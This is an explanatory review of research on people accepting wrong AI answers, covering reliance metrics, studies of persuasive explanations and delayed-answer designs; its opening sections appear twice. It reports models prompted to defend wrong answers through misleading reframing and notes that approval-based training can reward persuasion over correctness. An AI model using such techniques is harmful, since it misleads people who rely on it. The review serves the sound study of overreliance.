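# Interventions against overreliance on persuasive AI explanations

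## What counts as overreliance on an explanation, and how is it measured?

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's answer when that answer is wrong. Explanations matter because a language model can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and a reader who cannot check the answer has little else to judge it by. Researchers have tried withholding the answer until the person has decided alone, replacing the explanation with hints and questions, showing the arguments for and against the answer side by side, having two AIs debate, and marking how uncertain the system is. Whether any of these works depends on how researchers measure overreliance, and they have not agreed on a single measure.

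In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three automotive experts had determined the right answer for each car, and the AI was wrong on some listings, for example by calling an overpriced car fairly priced. Half of the participants also saw two partial assessments by the same model, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the technical specifications. On listings where these two agreed, the overall verdict looked confirmed, and participants who saw them rejected a wrong verdict only 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who did not. The agreement was not evidence that the verdict was right, because the researchers had picked the listings so that the AI was right on 75% of them whether or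 not the partial assessments agreed.

### The four outcomes

An AI answer is correct or wrong, and a person accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI correct** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

As a figure, overreliance is the share of wrong AI answers that people accept, and underreliance is the share of correct AI answers that people reject. Appropriate reliance covers the two remaining cells. If a task has only two possible answers, as with the cars, rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one, so the rate of appropriate reliance equals the accuracy of the final decisions. (With more options, a person can reject one wrong answer and choose another.)

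Overreliance looks lower when measured as a share of all decisions than as a share of the decisions where the AI was wrong. Participants who saw only the overall verdict on the cars, without partial assessments or written reasons, accepted wrong advice in 14.1% of all their decisions. Because the AI was wrong in only a quarter of those decisions, they accepted 56% of its wrong verdicts.

A fall in overreliance does not by itself show that an intervention has improved people's decisions. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) give the example of a task with ten decisions, of which the AI gets seven right. Someone who accepts all of the AI's answers makes seven correct decisions, while someone who rejects them all has zero overreliance but makes only three. An intervention that reduces acceptance of wrong answers may therefore have taught people to spot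 errors, or it may have made them more suspicious of all the AI's answers. To tell which happened, researchers also need to measure how often people accept correct answers.

Accuracy alone is no safer. Suppose a person cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones at all and accepts a share $a$ of them at random. If the AI is right with probability $p$, Schoeffer and colleagues show that the person's expected accuracy is

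$$(1-p) + (2p-1)\,a.$$

On a two-choice task, if the AI is right more than half the time, the accuracy of a person who accepts its answers blindly rises with the share they accept, $a$. With an AI that is 70% accurate, a person who blindly accepts half of its answers will be right 50% of the time, and one who blindly accepts 90% will be right 66% of the time. Accuracy improves by 16 points without any improvement in detecting the AI's errors.

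The same paper has a hypothetical pair of interventions that I find the clearest warning in this literature.

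## What counts as overreliance on an explanation, and how is it measured?

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's answer when that answer is wrong. Explanations can contribute to it because a language model can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and a reader who cannot check the answer has little else to judge it by. The remedies researchers have tried include withholding the answer until the person has decided alone, replacing the explanation with hints and questions, showing the arguments for and against the answer side by side, having two AIs debate, and marking how uncertain the system is. Whether any of these works depends on how overreliance is measured, and researchers have not agreed on a single measure.

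In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from GPT-5.1. Three automotive experts had determined the right answer for each car. The AI was wrong on some listings, for example when it called an overpriced car fairly priced. Half of the participants also saw two partial assessments by the same model, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the technical specifications. When the two agreed, they seemed to confirm the overall verdict. On those listings, participants who saw the partial assessments rejected wrong verdicts only 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for participants who did not see them. Yet agreement did not make the verdict more likely to be right, because the researchers had picked the listings so that the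 AI was right on 75% of them whether or not the partial assessments agreed.

### The four outcomes

An AI answer is correct or wrong, and a person accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| AI wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

As a figure, overreliance is the share of wrong AI answers that people accept, and underreliance is the share of correct AI answers that people reject. Appropriate reliance covers the two remaining cells. If a task has only two possible answers, as with the cars, rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one, so the rate of appropriate reliance equals the accuracy of the final decisions. (With more options, a person can reject one wrong answer and choose another.)

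The rate of overreliance depends on whether it is calculated over all decisions or only those where the AI was wrong. Participants who saw only the overall verdict on the cars, with no partial assessments or written reasons, accepted wrong advice in 14.1% of all their decisions. Since the AI was wrong in only a quarter of those decisions, they accepted 56% of its wrong verdicts.

A fall in overreliance does not by itself show that people are making better decisions. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a task with ten decisions, in which the AI gets seven right. Someone who accepts all of the AI's answers makes seven correct decisions, while someone who rejects them all makes only three but has zero overreliance. An intervention that reduces acceptance of wrong answers may therefore have taught people to spot errors, or it may have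 made them suspicious of everything the AI says. Distinguishing the two requires also measuring how often people accept the AI's correct answers.

Accuracy alone is no safer. Suppose a person cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones at all and accepts a share $a$ of them at random. If the AI is right with probability $p$, Schoeffer and colleagues show that the person's expected accuracy is

$$(1-p) + (2p-1)\,a.$$

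For any AI that is right more than half the time, this rises with $a$. If the AI is 70% accurate, a person who blindly accepts half of its answers will be right 50% of the time, and one who blindly accepts 90% will be right 66% of the time, a gain of 16 points without any improvement in detecting wrong answers.

Their paper also imagines two interventions that both lift accuracy from 50% to 60%, again with an AI that is right 70% of the time. Under one of them people accept only 30% of the answers, all of them correct. Overreliance is then zero, but people throw away four-sevenths of the correct answers. Under the other, people accept 90% of the answers, and the few that they reject are all correct ones. Overreliance is then 100%. A study that reported only accuracy would call the two interventions equally good. (Both leave people worse off than if they had simply let the AI decide.)

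### Discrimination and acceptance bias

What one wants to know is how well people tell correct answers from wrong ones, apart from how readily they accept answers in general. The first ability is discrimination and the general readiness is acceptance bias. Signal detection theory, a set of methods from the psychology of perception, gives a formula for each. Let $H$ be the share of correct AI answers that a person accepts and $F$ the share of wrong AI answers that the person accepts, so that $F$ is overreliance. Then

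$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr].$$

The function $z$ converts a share into the point on the bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1, and 16% becomes about −1. The conversion stretches differences near the extremes, so going from 50% to 60% adds 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% adds 1.1. This fits the intuition that near-perfect performance is hard to improve.

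The formulas come from a model in which each answer, together with any explanation, strikes the person as more or less convincing. Correct answers and wrong answers each follow a bell curve of convincingness. Correct answers are somewhat more convincing on average, but the curves overlap. The person accepts any answer above some threshold. $d'$ is the distance between the averages of the two curves, and $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If people accept correct and wrong answers equally often, $d'$ is 0, whatever that rate is. A negative $c$ means that the person leans towards accepting answers, and a positive $c$ means that they lean towards rejecting them. If explanations make correct and wrong answers more convincing by the same amount, both curves move up while the threshold stays fixed, so $c$ falls and $d'$ doesn't change.

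However, $z$ is infinite at 0% and 100%, and individual participants often have those acceptance rates because they see so few wrong answers (four each in the car study). A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers, so a person who accepts none of four wrong answers gets a corrected rate of 0.5/5, or 10%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, computes $d'$ in this way.

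The car study, which had four groups of 60 people, shows what the formulas add. One group saw only the overall verdict, another also saw the partial assessments, another saw the verdict with a short written explanation, and the last saw everything. The first two columns of figures and the accuracies below come from the results of Mishra and colleagues. $d'$ and $c$ are calculated from them by applying the formulas to each group as a whole.

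| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ | $c$ | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.31 | −0.31 | 61.8% |
| Verdict and partial assessments | 72.1% | 63.6% | 0.24 | −0.47 | 63.1% |
| Verdict and explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 0.33 | −0.42 | 63.9% |
| Everything | 77.4% | 64.6% | 0.38 | −0.56 | 66.9% |

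In the top row, for the group that saw only the verdict, $z(67.8\%)$ is 0.46 and $z(56.2\%)$ is 0.16, which gives a $d'$ of 0.31 (calculated from unrounded values) and a $c$ of −0.31. In the bottom row, for the group that saw everything, the two values are 0.75 and 0.37, so $d'$ is 0.38 and $c$ is −0.56. Discrimination rose by 0.07, while the bias towards acceptance grew by 0.25, more than three times as much. If one correct and one wrong verdict were drawn at random, the model of two bell curves implies that the correct one would seem more convincing about equally often to both groups, 59 times in 100 to the first and 61 to the second.

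Accuracy still rose by five points while overreliance rose by more than eight, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. With the richer display, participants gained 7.2 correct decisions per hundred by accepting good advice more often and lost 2.1 by accepting bad advice more often. With a less accurate AI, the same increase in acceptance would help less, and at some error rate it would reduce accuracy. Participants would have done better still by accepting all the advice, which would have made them 75% accurate.

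The evidence on wrong verdicts is thinner than the evidence on correct ones, as in most studies that use a reasonably accurate AI. Each group made 720 decisions about correct verdicts but only 240 about wrong ones, and the wrong ones came from a pool of just 16 listings. Behaviour on correct verdicts differed clearly across the four groups (p = .0008), but behaviour on wrong verdicts did not differ detectably (p = .218). Pooling the groups in pairs gives a sharper comparison. The partial assessments lowered the rejection of wrong verdicts from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = .040), whereas the written explanations lowered it only from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could easily be chance. So there is decent evidence that the partial assessments made overreliance worse, and no good evidence that the written explanations did. The analysis did not find that either addition changed acceptance differently for correct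 and wrong verdicts, as it would have to if it helped people tell them apart.

The pre-registered result of the same experiment, however, was that explanations significantly increased "appropriate reliance", which the study defines as the accuracy of the final decision. The result is correct under that definition, but a reader who saw only this result would probably think the explanations had helped people catch the AI's mistakes.

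### First and final decisions

A person who accepts an AI's advice may not have relied on it. A buyer who calls a car overpriced after the AI has said so may have followed the advice or may have thought so already. Many experiments therefore ask participants to decide alone, show them the AI's answer, and then have them decide again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can infer reliance only when the first decision differs from the advice.

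Two measures build on this procedure, both from work by Max Schemmer and colleagues in 2023. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe them in a review of 22 experiments. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) looks at the cases in which the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) at the cases in which the person starts out right and the AI is wrong:

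$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to the AI's correct answer}}{\text{cases: person first wrong, AI correct}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{keeps own correct answer}}{\text{cases: person first correct, AI wrong}}$$

The ideal score is 100% on both measures. Someone who always switches scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who never switches scores the reverse, so the two must be reported together, for the same reason as $H$ and $F$.

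*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on topics from skin cancer to deepfakes. When people had first disagreed with the AI, they accepted its correct advice in 34% of cases and its wrong advice in 20%. If we put these rates into the signal-detection formulas, $d'$ is about 0.43 and $c$ is about +0.63. Discrimination is again poor, but here the bias is towards rejecting advice. Berger and colleagues built their own signal-detection model of advice-taking and also concluded that people cannot tell good advice from bad well enough and take too little advice.

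That looks like the opposite of the car buyers, who leaned towards acceptance. Much of the gap may come from the measure, because the figures from the ten datasets cover only people who had already committed to a different answer from the AI's, while the car study also counts people who would have agreed with the AI anyway. The $c$ values from the two designs are therefore not comparable.

The two-step procedure also has drawbacks. It leaves out every case in which the person and the AI start from the same wrong answer. If a persuasive explanation makes someone sure of a mistake they were half inclined to make, neither RAIR nor RSR will register the harm, although the plain share of wrong answers accepted does. People may also anchor on their first answer, a risk that Schoeffer and colleagues raise in defence of one-step designs. They also point out that many real decisions involve no solo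 attempt. Finally, deciding alone first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes a person think before they can accept an AI answer, so an experiment that imposes it on every group is testing explanations on people who have already had one of the remedies. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used the two-step design at least in part.

Of the experiments in their review, 16 reported accuracy, 13 reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance. The term "overreliance" also does not always refer to the same quantity. One formula in the review divides the number of correct first decisions that people changed to wrong ones by all initial disagreements with the AI, including those in which the AI was right. On the figures from the ten datasets, this gives roughly 8%, compared with 20% when dividing only by the disagreements in which the AI was wrong.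 Schoeffer and colleagues sometimes apply the term to anyone who accepts the AI's advice more often than the AI is right.

Older measures ignore whether the AI was correct. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) describes the main ones. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction is how often people change their decision after seeing the advice. For numerical estimates, the weight of advice is the distance a person moves towards the AI's figure, divided by the distance between that figure and their first estimate. Someone who first guesses 100, is advised 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5. These all measure how much the AI influenced people, so a fall in any of them is an improvement only if the AI was wrong.

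### Why asking people about trust is not enough

Many studies also ask participants how much they trust the system, which is easy to do. In the review, 20 of the 22 experiments collected ratings of trust, confidence, usefulness or something similar. But trust is an attitude towards a system as a whole, while reliance is what a person does with a particular answer, so either can occur without the other. Eckhardt and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge may distrust it after a bad experience and still base a sentence on it, for lack of an alternative or to hand off responsibility. People can also trust a system without relying on it, since they may trust it greatly merely because it tends to agree with them.

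Even an honest trust rating cannot measure overreliance, because it is a single number for the whole system and does not show whether a person accepted the correct answers and rejected the wrong ones. When an explanation raises trust, the person may have become better or worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, or may just be accepting more answers regardless of whether they are correct.

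### False trust and the AI's error rate

A behavioural measure with "trust" in its name avoids this problem but brings another. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Overreliance starts from the wrong answers and asks how many of them people accept. False trust starts from the accepted answers and asks how many of them are wrong. For someone deciding whether to act on an answer that a colleague has already approved, false trust is arguably the more useful figure. In the notation used above, with $p$ for the accuracy of the AI,

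$$\text{false trust} = \frac{(1-p)\,F}{(1-p)\,F + p\,H}.$$

The formula for false trust includes the AI's error rate, $1-p$, so false trust can change a great deal while people behave exactly as before. The car buyers who saw everything accepted 77.4% of correct verdicts and 64.6% of wrong ones. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, their false trust is about 22%. If they kept the same habits, it would be 45% with an AI that is right half the time and 4% with one that is right 95% of the time. A person who accepts answers at random has a false trust equal to the AI's error rate, so that rate is the baseline for interpreting any published figure.

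Palod and colleagues fixed the AI's accuracy at 50% because they reasoned that with a near-perfect AI, false trust is rare and every type of explanation looks good. Their participants were high-school graduates who judged eight AI answers, four correct and four wrong, to hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. False trust was 47.3% among people who saw only the answer, slightly below the 50% expected from random acceptance.

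General caution also improves scores on this measure, up to a point. If the car buyers kept their discrimination of 0.38 but became very reluctant to accept verdicts, with a $c$ of +1, their false trust would fall from 22% to 16%, but they would reject about 79% of the correct verdicts.

False trust and overreliance can move in opposite directions. In the exam experiment, people who saw the AI's answer with a one-sided explanation, which argued only for that answer, had a false trust of 43.9%, compared with 47.3% for those who saw the answer alone. Yet the study's other figures imply that the explanation group accepted more of the wrong answers, about 58% compared with 53%. Their false trust was lower because the explanation raised acceptance of correct answers by more, from 60.9% to 75.0%, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of the answers they accepted. The five-point difference in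 accepting wrong answers may well be noise, since each group had 25 people and made about a hundred judgments of wrong answers.

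## Why do explanations lead people to accept wrong answers?

Explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's answer without helping them judge whether it is right, even though an explanation of a wrong answer might be expected to reveal the error. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this effect in 1,626 people who judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. They had help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so people did almost no better overall than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

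Researchers have proposed at least three accounts of why this happens, and they imply different remedies.

### Competence, effort and verification

The simplest account is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and pay little attention to its content. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work suggesting that the mere presence of an explanation raises trust. If this is the only effect, explanations should raise acceptance of correct and wrong answers alike, and a poor explanation should raise it nearly as much as a good one.

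Vasconcelos and colleagues think that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, though not always consciously. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people have no reason to check it. If this account is right, explanations should reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check, and people should overrely less when more money is at stake.

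In five experiments, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually set to be right 80% of the time. It explained its answer by highlighting a path, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The highlighted path made no detectable difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50. The researchers had expected a reduction in the 25 by 25 mazes too. In later experiments, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to follow. A highlighted path is easier to check than a list of moves such as "left, up, right". Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

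So overreliance isn't inevitable, but the mazes were a favourable case because every mistake was visible in the explanation, like a line through a wall. Mistakes in a language model's prose are seldom that easy to see.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. The paper compares the maze to computer science problems that take a long search to solve but are quick to check once someone supplies a solution. A legal path proves that the exit is right, but the check can be inconclusive if the path is illegal, because a legal one may still exist. Most explanations in the research literature offer no such check. If a classifier highlights the words in a review that influenced it most, the reader learns something about the classifier but still has to work out whether the review is positive.

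Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations allowed people to verify the AI's answer in five tasks, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened without explanations. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published, so their table illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

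The effort and verification accounts overlap a good deal, because an explanation that lets people verify an answer also reduces the effort of checking it. They differ when an explanation contains nothing to check. More pay might then make people work harder on the task itself, but it could not make the explanation more useful.

### Does persuasive wording make it worse?

If explanations lead people to accept wrong answers by persuading them, more persuasive explanations should lead people to accept more wrong answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 320 people recruited online. Working from short profiles, half of them predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a course, and the other half predicted whether a person's income was above a threshold. GPT-4o supplied a prediction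 for each case and was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the prompt. Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether their choice was correct.

The researchers had predicted in a preregistered plan that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and lower accuracy. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four displays (p = 0.44). Reliance, the share of cases in which people followed the AI, did differ (p = 0.03), but not in the predicted order. Only the neutral explanations raised reliance significantly above its level with predictions alone. The persuasive ones came close, but reliance tapered off with the extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because the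 exaggerated language put people off.

When the researchers looked at correct and incorrect predictions separately, explanations seemed to raise acceptance of incorrect predictions as much as acceptance of correct ones, and sometimes more. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall rise in reliance. The same is true of their finding that people took longest to respond after the extremely persuasive explanations. The share of people who were more accurate than the AI was 30% with predictions alone, 31% with neutral explanations, and 23% and 24% with the two persuasive kinds, but these differences were not statistically significant.

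The competence account fits these results best, because a plain explanation was enough to raise reliance and stronger rhetoric did not raise it further. The verification account from Vasconcelos and colleagues predicts no change in overreliance when an explanation doesn't make checking easier, so it would not have predicted a rise. It does explain why accuracy didn't improve, since no one can tell from an argument about study time and absences whether a particular student passed.

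### How a model makes a wrong answer look right

A model can defend a wrong answer without saying much that is false. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) asked models to convince an audience that an incorrect answer was correct. One problem asked whether a second sentence followed from a first, contradicted it, or did neither. The first sentence described two young boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into a body of water, and the second said that two boys were throwing pebbles into a body of water. The correct answer is that the second follows. Told to argue for "neither", GPT-4 wrote that the second sentence was accurate but left out details such as the boys' clothes. That is true, but a sentence can follow from another without repeating every detail.

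Ajwani and colleagues call this reframing, and found it in more than 90% of the explanations for problems of this kind. For common-sense questions, the models more often picked out evidence that favoured the wrong option and presented the other options as weaker. They also used words such as "definitely" and "clearly", but the prompts had asked them to argue that the answer was "definitely correct". The percentages are approximate because another language model, GPT-4 Turbo, labelled the strategies.

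Human raters scored how convincing the wrong answers to the common-sense questions were, before and after reading an explanation. With GPT-4's explanations, the average score rose from 2.96 to 3.53 out of 5. With the other two models' explanations, it rose by only 0.06 and 0.10. The raters did not have to choose an answer, and the researchers had deliberately picked wrong answers that were nearly right. The raters also gave GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness. A reader who checked each statement in such an explanation might find nothing wrong and still accept the wrong answer. To catch the error, the reader has to notice that the explanation leaves something out or doesn't answer the question.

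Training on human approval can reward a model for being persuasive whether or not it is correct, so its explanations can mislead people even if nobody instructed it to.

### When explanations do help

The best recent evidence in favour of explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten difficult LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, choosing the questions so that six answers were right and four were wrong. Each of four groups of 20 students saw a different display.

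| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model's stated probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the model's explanations accepted more of its correct answers and corrected more of its errors. They were the only group to beat the model's accuracy of 60%, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

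"Corrected" means that a student rejected the AI's answer and picked the right one of the four options, so the table doesn't show overreliance directly. Overreliance with the model's explanations was at most 52.5%. Even at that rate, $d'$ would be about 1.17, far above the 0.38 for the car buyers who saw everything in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues.

The result needs replication. Each group made only 80 decisions about wrong answers. Students who saw the model's explanations corrected the answer in 38 of them, and those who saw only its answers did so in 22. The accuracy advantage held up in comparisons with each of the other groups (p < .001). For the correction of errors, Cohen and colleagues report only an overall test across the four groups. Its statistic is identical to the one they give for accuracy (H = 22.30), which may be a copying error.

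The competence account does not easily explain this experiment, because students did much worse with the expert explanations than with the model's, although both were equally visible. Verification seems more promising, because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check an argument against the text. But Fok and Weld had classed the LSAT explanations used by Bansal and colleagues as not allowing verification, so their theory did not obviously predict this success.

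The way Cohen and colleagues generated the explanations may account for this result. Their prompt asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on every answer option, and they showed the output unedited. If students saw all of it, they could read the model's comments on the right option even when it chose the wrong one. They would have been comparing four short assessments rather than reading one argument for one answer. The experiment would then be weak evidence for one-sided explanations.

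The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles in which people infer the picture missing from a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either in words or as a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer, and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed after the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. In a separate experiment, students who saw explanations in words corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any display, though the differences fell just short of significance (p = .055). Cohen and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to translate a verbal explanation back into spatial relations. They also caution that the puzzles and the LSAT questions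 used different models and explanations of different quality, so comparing the two cannot show why the results differed.

No single account covers both the LSAT result and the one from Marusich and colleagues. The most plausible reading is that explanations have two effects. Their presence makes people somewhat readier to accept any answer, which fits the rise in reliance on predictions that nobody could verify. Their content can also help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but only if it gives them something to check and the check is worth the effort. Apparently the LSAT explanations met these conditions and the explanations of the visual puzzles did not.

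### Is the answer alone enough?

Some of the apparent effect of an explanation may come from the answer itself. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice would almost always be wrong and told the model to answer briefly, so the experiments tested the effect of having an answer available, not the effect of a long explanation.

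Without the AI and without payment for accuracy, participants declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the time, depending on the experiment. With the AI, they declined between 1% and 6% of the time. The drop was just as large when the advice appeared automatically as when participants had to request it. Across the experiments that measured correctness, people answered correctly 27.5% of the time without the AI and 9.2% with it. So the advice displaced correct answers that people would otherwise have given, as well as replacing "I don't know" with guesses. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

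Paying participants 10 cents for a correct answer and charging them 10 cents for a wrong one helped a little. They asked for advice less often and got more answers right, as the effort account predicts, but they were still far less willing to decline to answer than people without the AI. In the experiment that reminded them of the payment rule before every question, those with the AI declined only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it. Based on the average results, participants would lose about 36 cents over the six questions with the AI and about 3 cents without it.

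These figures show how people treat bad advice, so they provide little evidence about the usual effect of an AI that is mostly right. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether good advice reduces "I don't know" answers as much as bad advice does.

An AI's argument can make people much more likely to accept a wrong answer than the answer alone would. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with 420 students, who first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. For each student, an AI then recommended the wrong answer to the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence. When the AI only stated the wrong answer, 17% of students switched to it, compared with 42% when it argued for the answer in a conversation. This gap may overstate the effect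 of a written explanation alone, because an AI in a conversation can also respond to objections.

The earlier questions in that experiment suggest that argument can also help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Among students who received no feedback and had disagreed with the AI, those who conversed with it accepted 81% of its correct answers and 48% of its wrong ones. Those who saw only its answers accepted 25% and 32%, so they showed no ability to tell the two apart. This analysis was exploratory, and the correct and wrong answers went to different groups of students. It concerned questions on which the students had felt confident. Two other experiments ended with a question on which each student had felt unsure, and there the AI was no more persuasive when right than when wrong. Checking an argument takes some knowledge of the subject, which people who consult an AI often lack.

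### Do repeated errors teach people caution?

Jones and colleagues ran their experiments mainly to find out whether people learn to distrust an AI that keeps misleading them. The AI argued for the correct answer in each of four conversations with some students, and for the wrong answer every time with others. A fifth conversation then tested how readily the students would change their minds.

People learned to resist an AI that had been wrong, but only if the researchers told them the correct answer after each conversation. In the experiment with 420 students, among those who received this feedback, the AI with a perfect record talked 67% out of their correct answer, while the AI that had been wrong four times talked 21% out of theirs. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, which ended with a question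 the students were unsure about, the reliable AI persuaded 90% and the unreliable one 89%.

Feedback did not always make students cautious enough. An AI they had just seen be wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of those who were unsure of the last question. Trust seems to start high and fall as people see errors, so those who never see them have little reason to become more careful. Some students without feedback still rated the unreliable AI as wrong more often than the reliable one, at 4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale, yet they followed its advice just as readily on the last question.

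Outside an experiment, feedback often comes late or not at all, and people tend to ask about things they can't judge for themselves. Even prompt feedback may not make people much more cautious if the AI is usually right. Participants in the study by Marusich and colleagues learned the outcome after every case, and explanations still increased their reliance. The AI's predictions were right about 70% of the time, so most of that feedback would have rewarded participants for following them.

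## Does delaying or withholding the AI's answer help?

Some researchers have changed the procedure instead of relying on feedback to make people careful. They add a cognitive forcing function, such as having people make a first decision without the AI. The idea of cognitive forcing comes from medicine.

### From medical checks to AI advice

Doctors often misdiagnose patients because of a bias or because they put the evidence together badly, even when they have the knowledge to get it right. Medical schools can teach students about these pitfalls in advance, whereas a cognitive forcing function acts at the moment of the decision. It may be a checklist, a pause before the diagnosis becomes final, or a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They cite medical studies in which forcing functions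 improved diagnosis more than teaching did.

The theory behind delaying or withholding the AI's answer divides thinking into two processes. System 1 is fast and automatic and relies on rules of thumb, while System 2 is slow and deliberate. People use System 1 for most decisions because it takes less effort and usually works well. Experts also depend on it when they recognise a familiar pattern.

Buçinca and colleagues argue that people seldom study each AI explanation. Instead, they form a rule of thumb about the system as a whole, such as "it is usually right", and follow it. This adds a reason to the competence account of overreliance, and it implies that a better explanation won't help people who don't read it closely. A forcing function, such as delaying the AI's answer, is supposed to interrupt the rule of thumb and prompt slower, more deliberate thinking (System 2).

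The effort account of Vasconcelos and colleagues leads to a similar expectation, because someone who has already worked out an answer needs little extra effort to compare it with the AI's. But a forcing function adds no information about the case, so a person who knows nothing about the subject will have no basis for rejecting a wrong answer, however long they think.

### How each design works

Participants in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues saw a photograph of a meal. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from another list of about ten. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised in the photograph and suggested four replacements for the one highest in carbohydrate. It explained each suggestion with two figures, the estimated reduction in carbohydrate and the similarity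 in flavour.

The researchers delayed this help in three ways:

- **Decide first.** The participant made both choices alone. The AI's suggestion and explanation then appeared, and the participant could change the choices or keep them. The researchers expected people to read the explanation out of curiosity when the AI disagreed with them.
- **Wait.** A message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds. The hope was that people would form their own guess in the meantime and check the explanation against it.
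- **Ask.** The screen showed a button for seeing the AI's suggestion, and participants who never clicked it never saw one. Buçinca and colleagues considered this a light form of forcing. They also cite evidence that people resist advice they didn't ask for when it contradicts their first idea.

Two comparison groups saw the suggestion and explanation at once. One of them also saw the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain. Another group had no AI.

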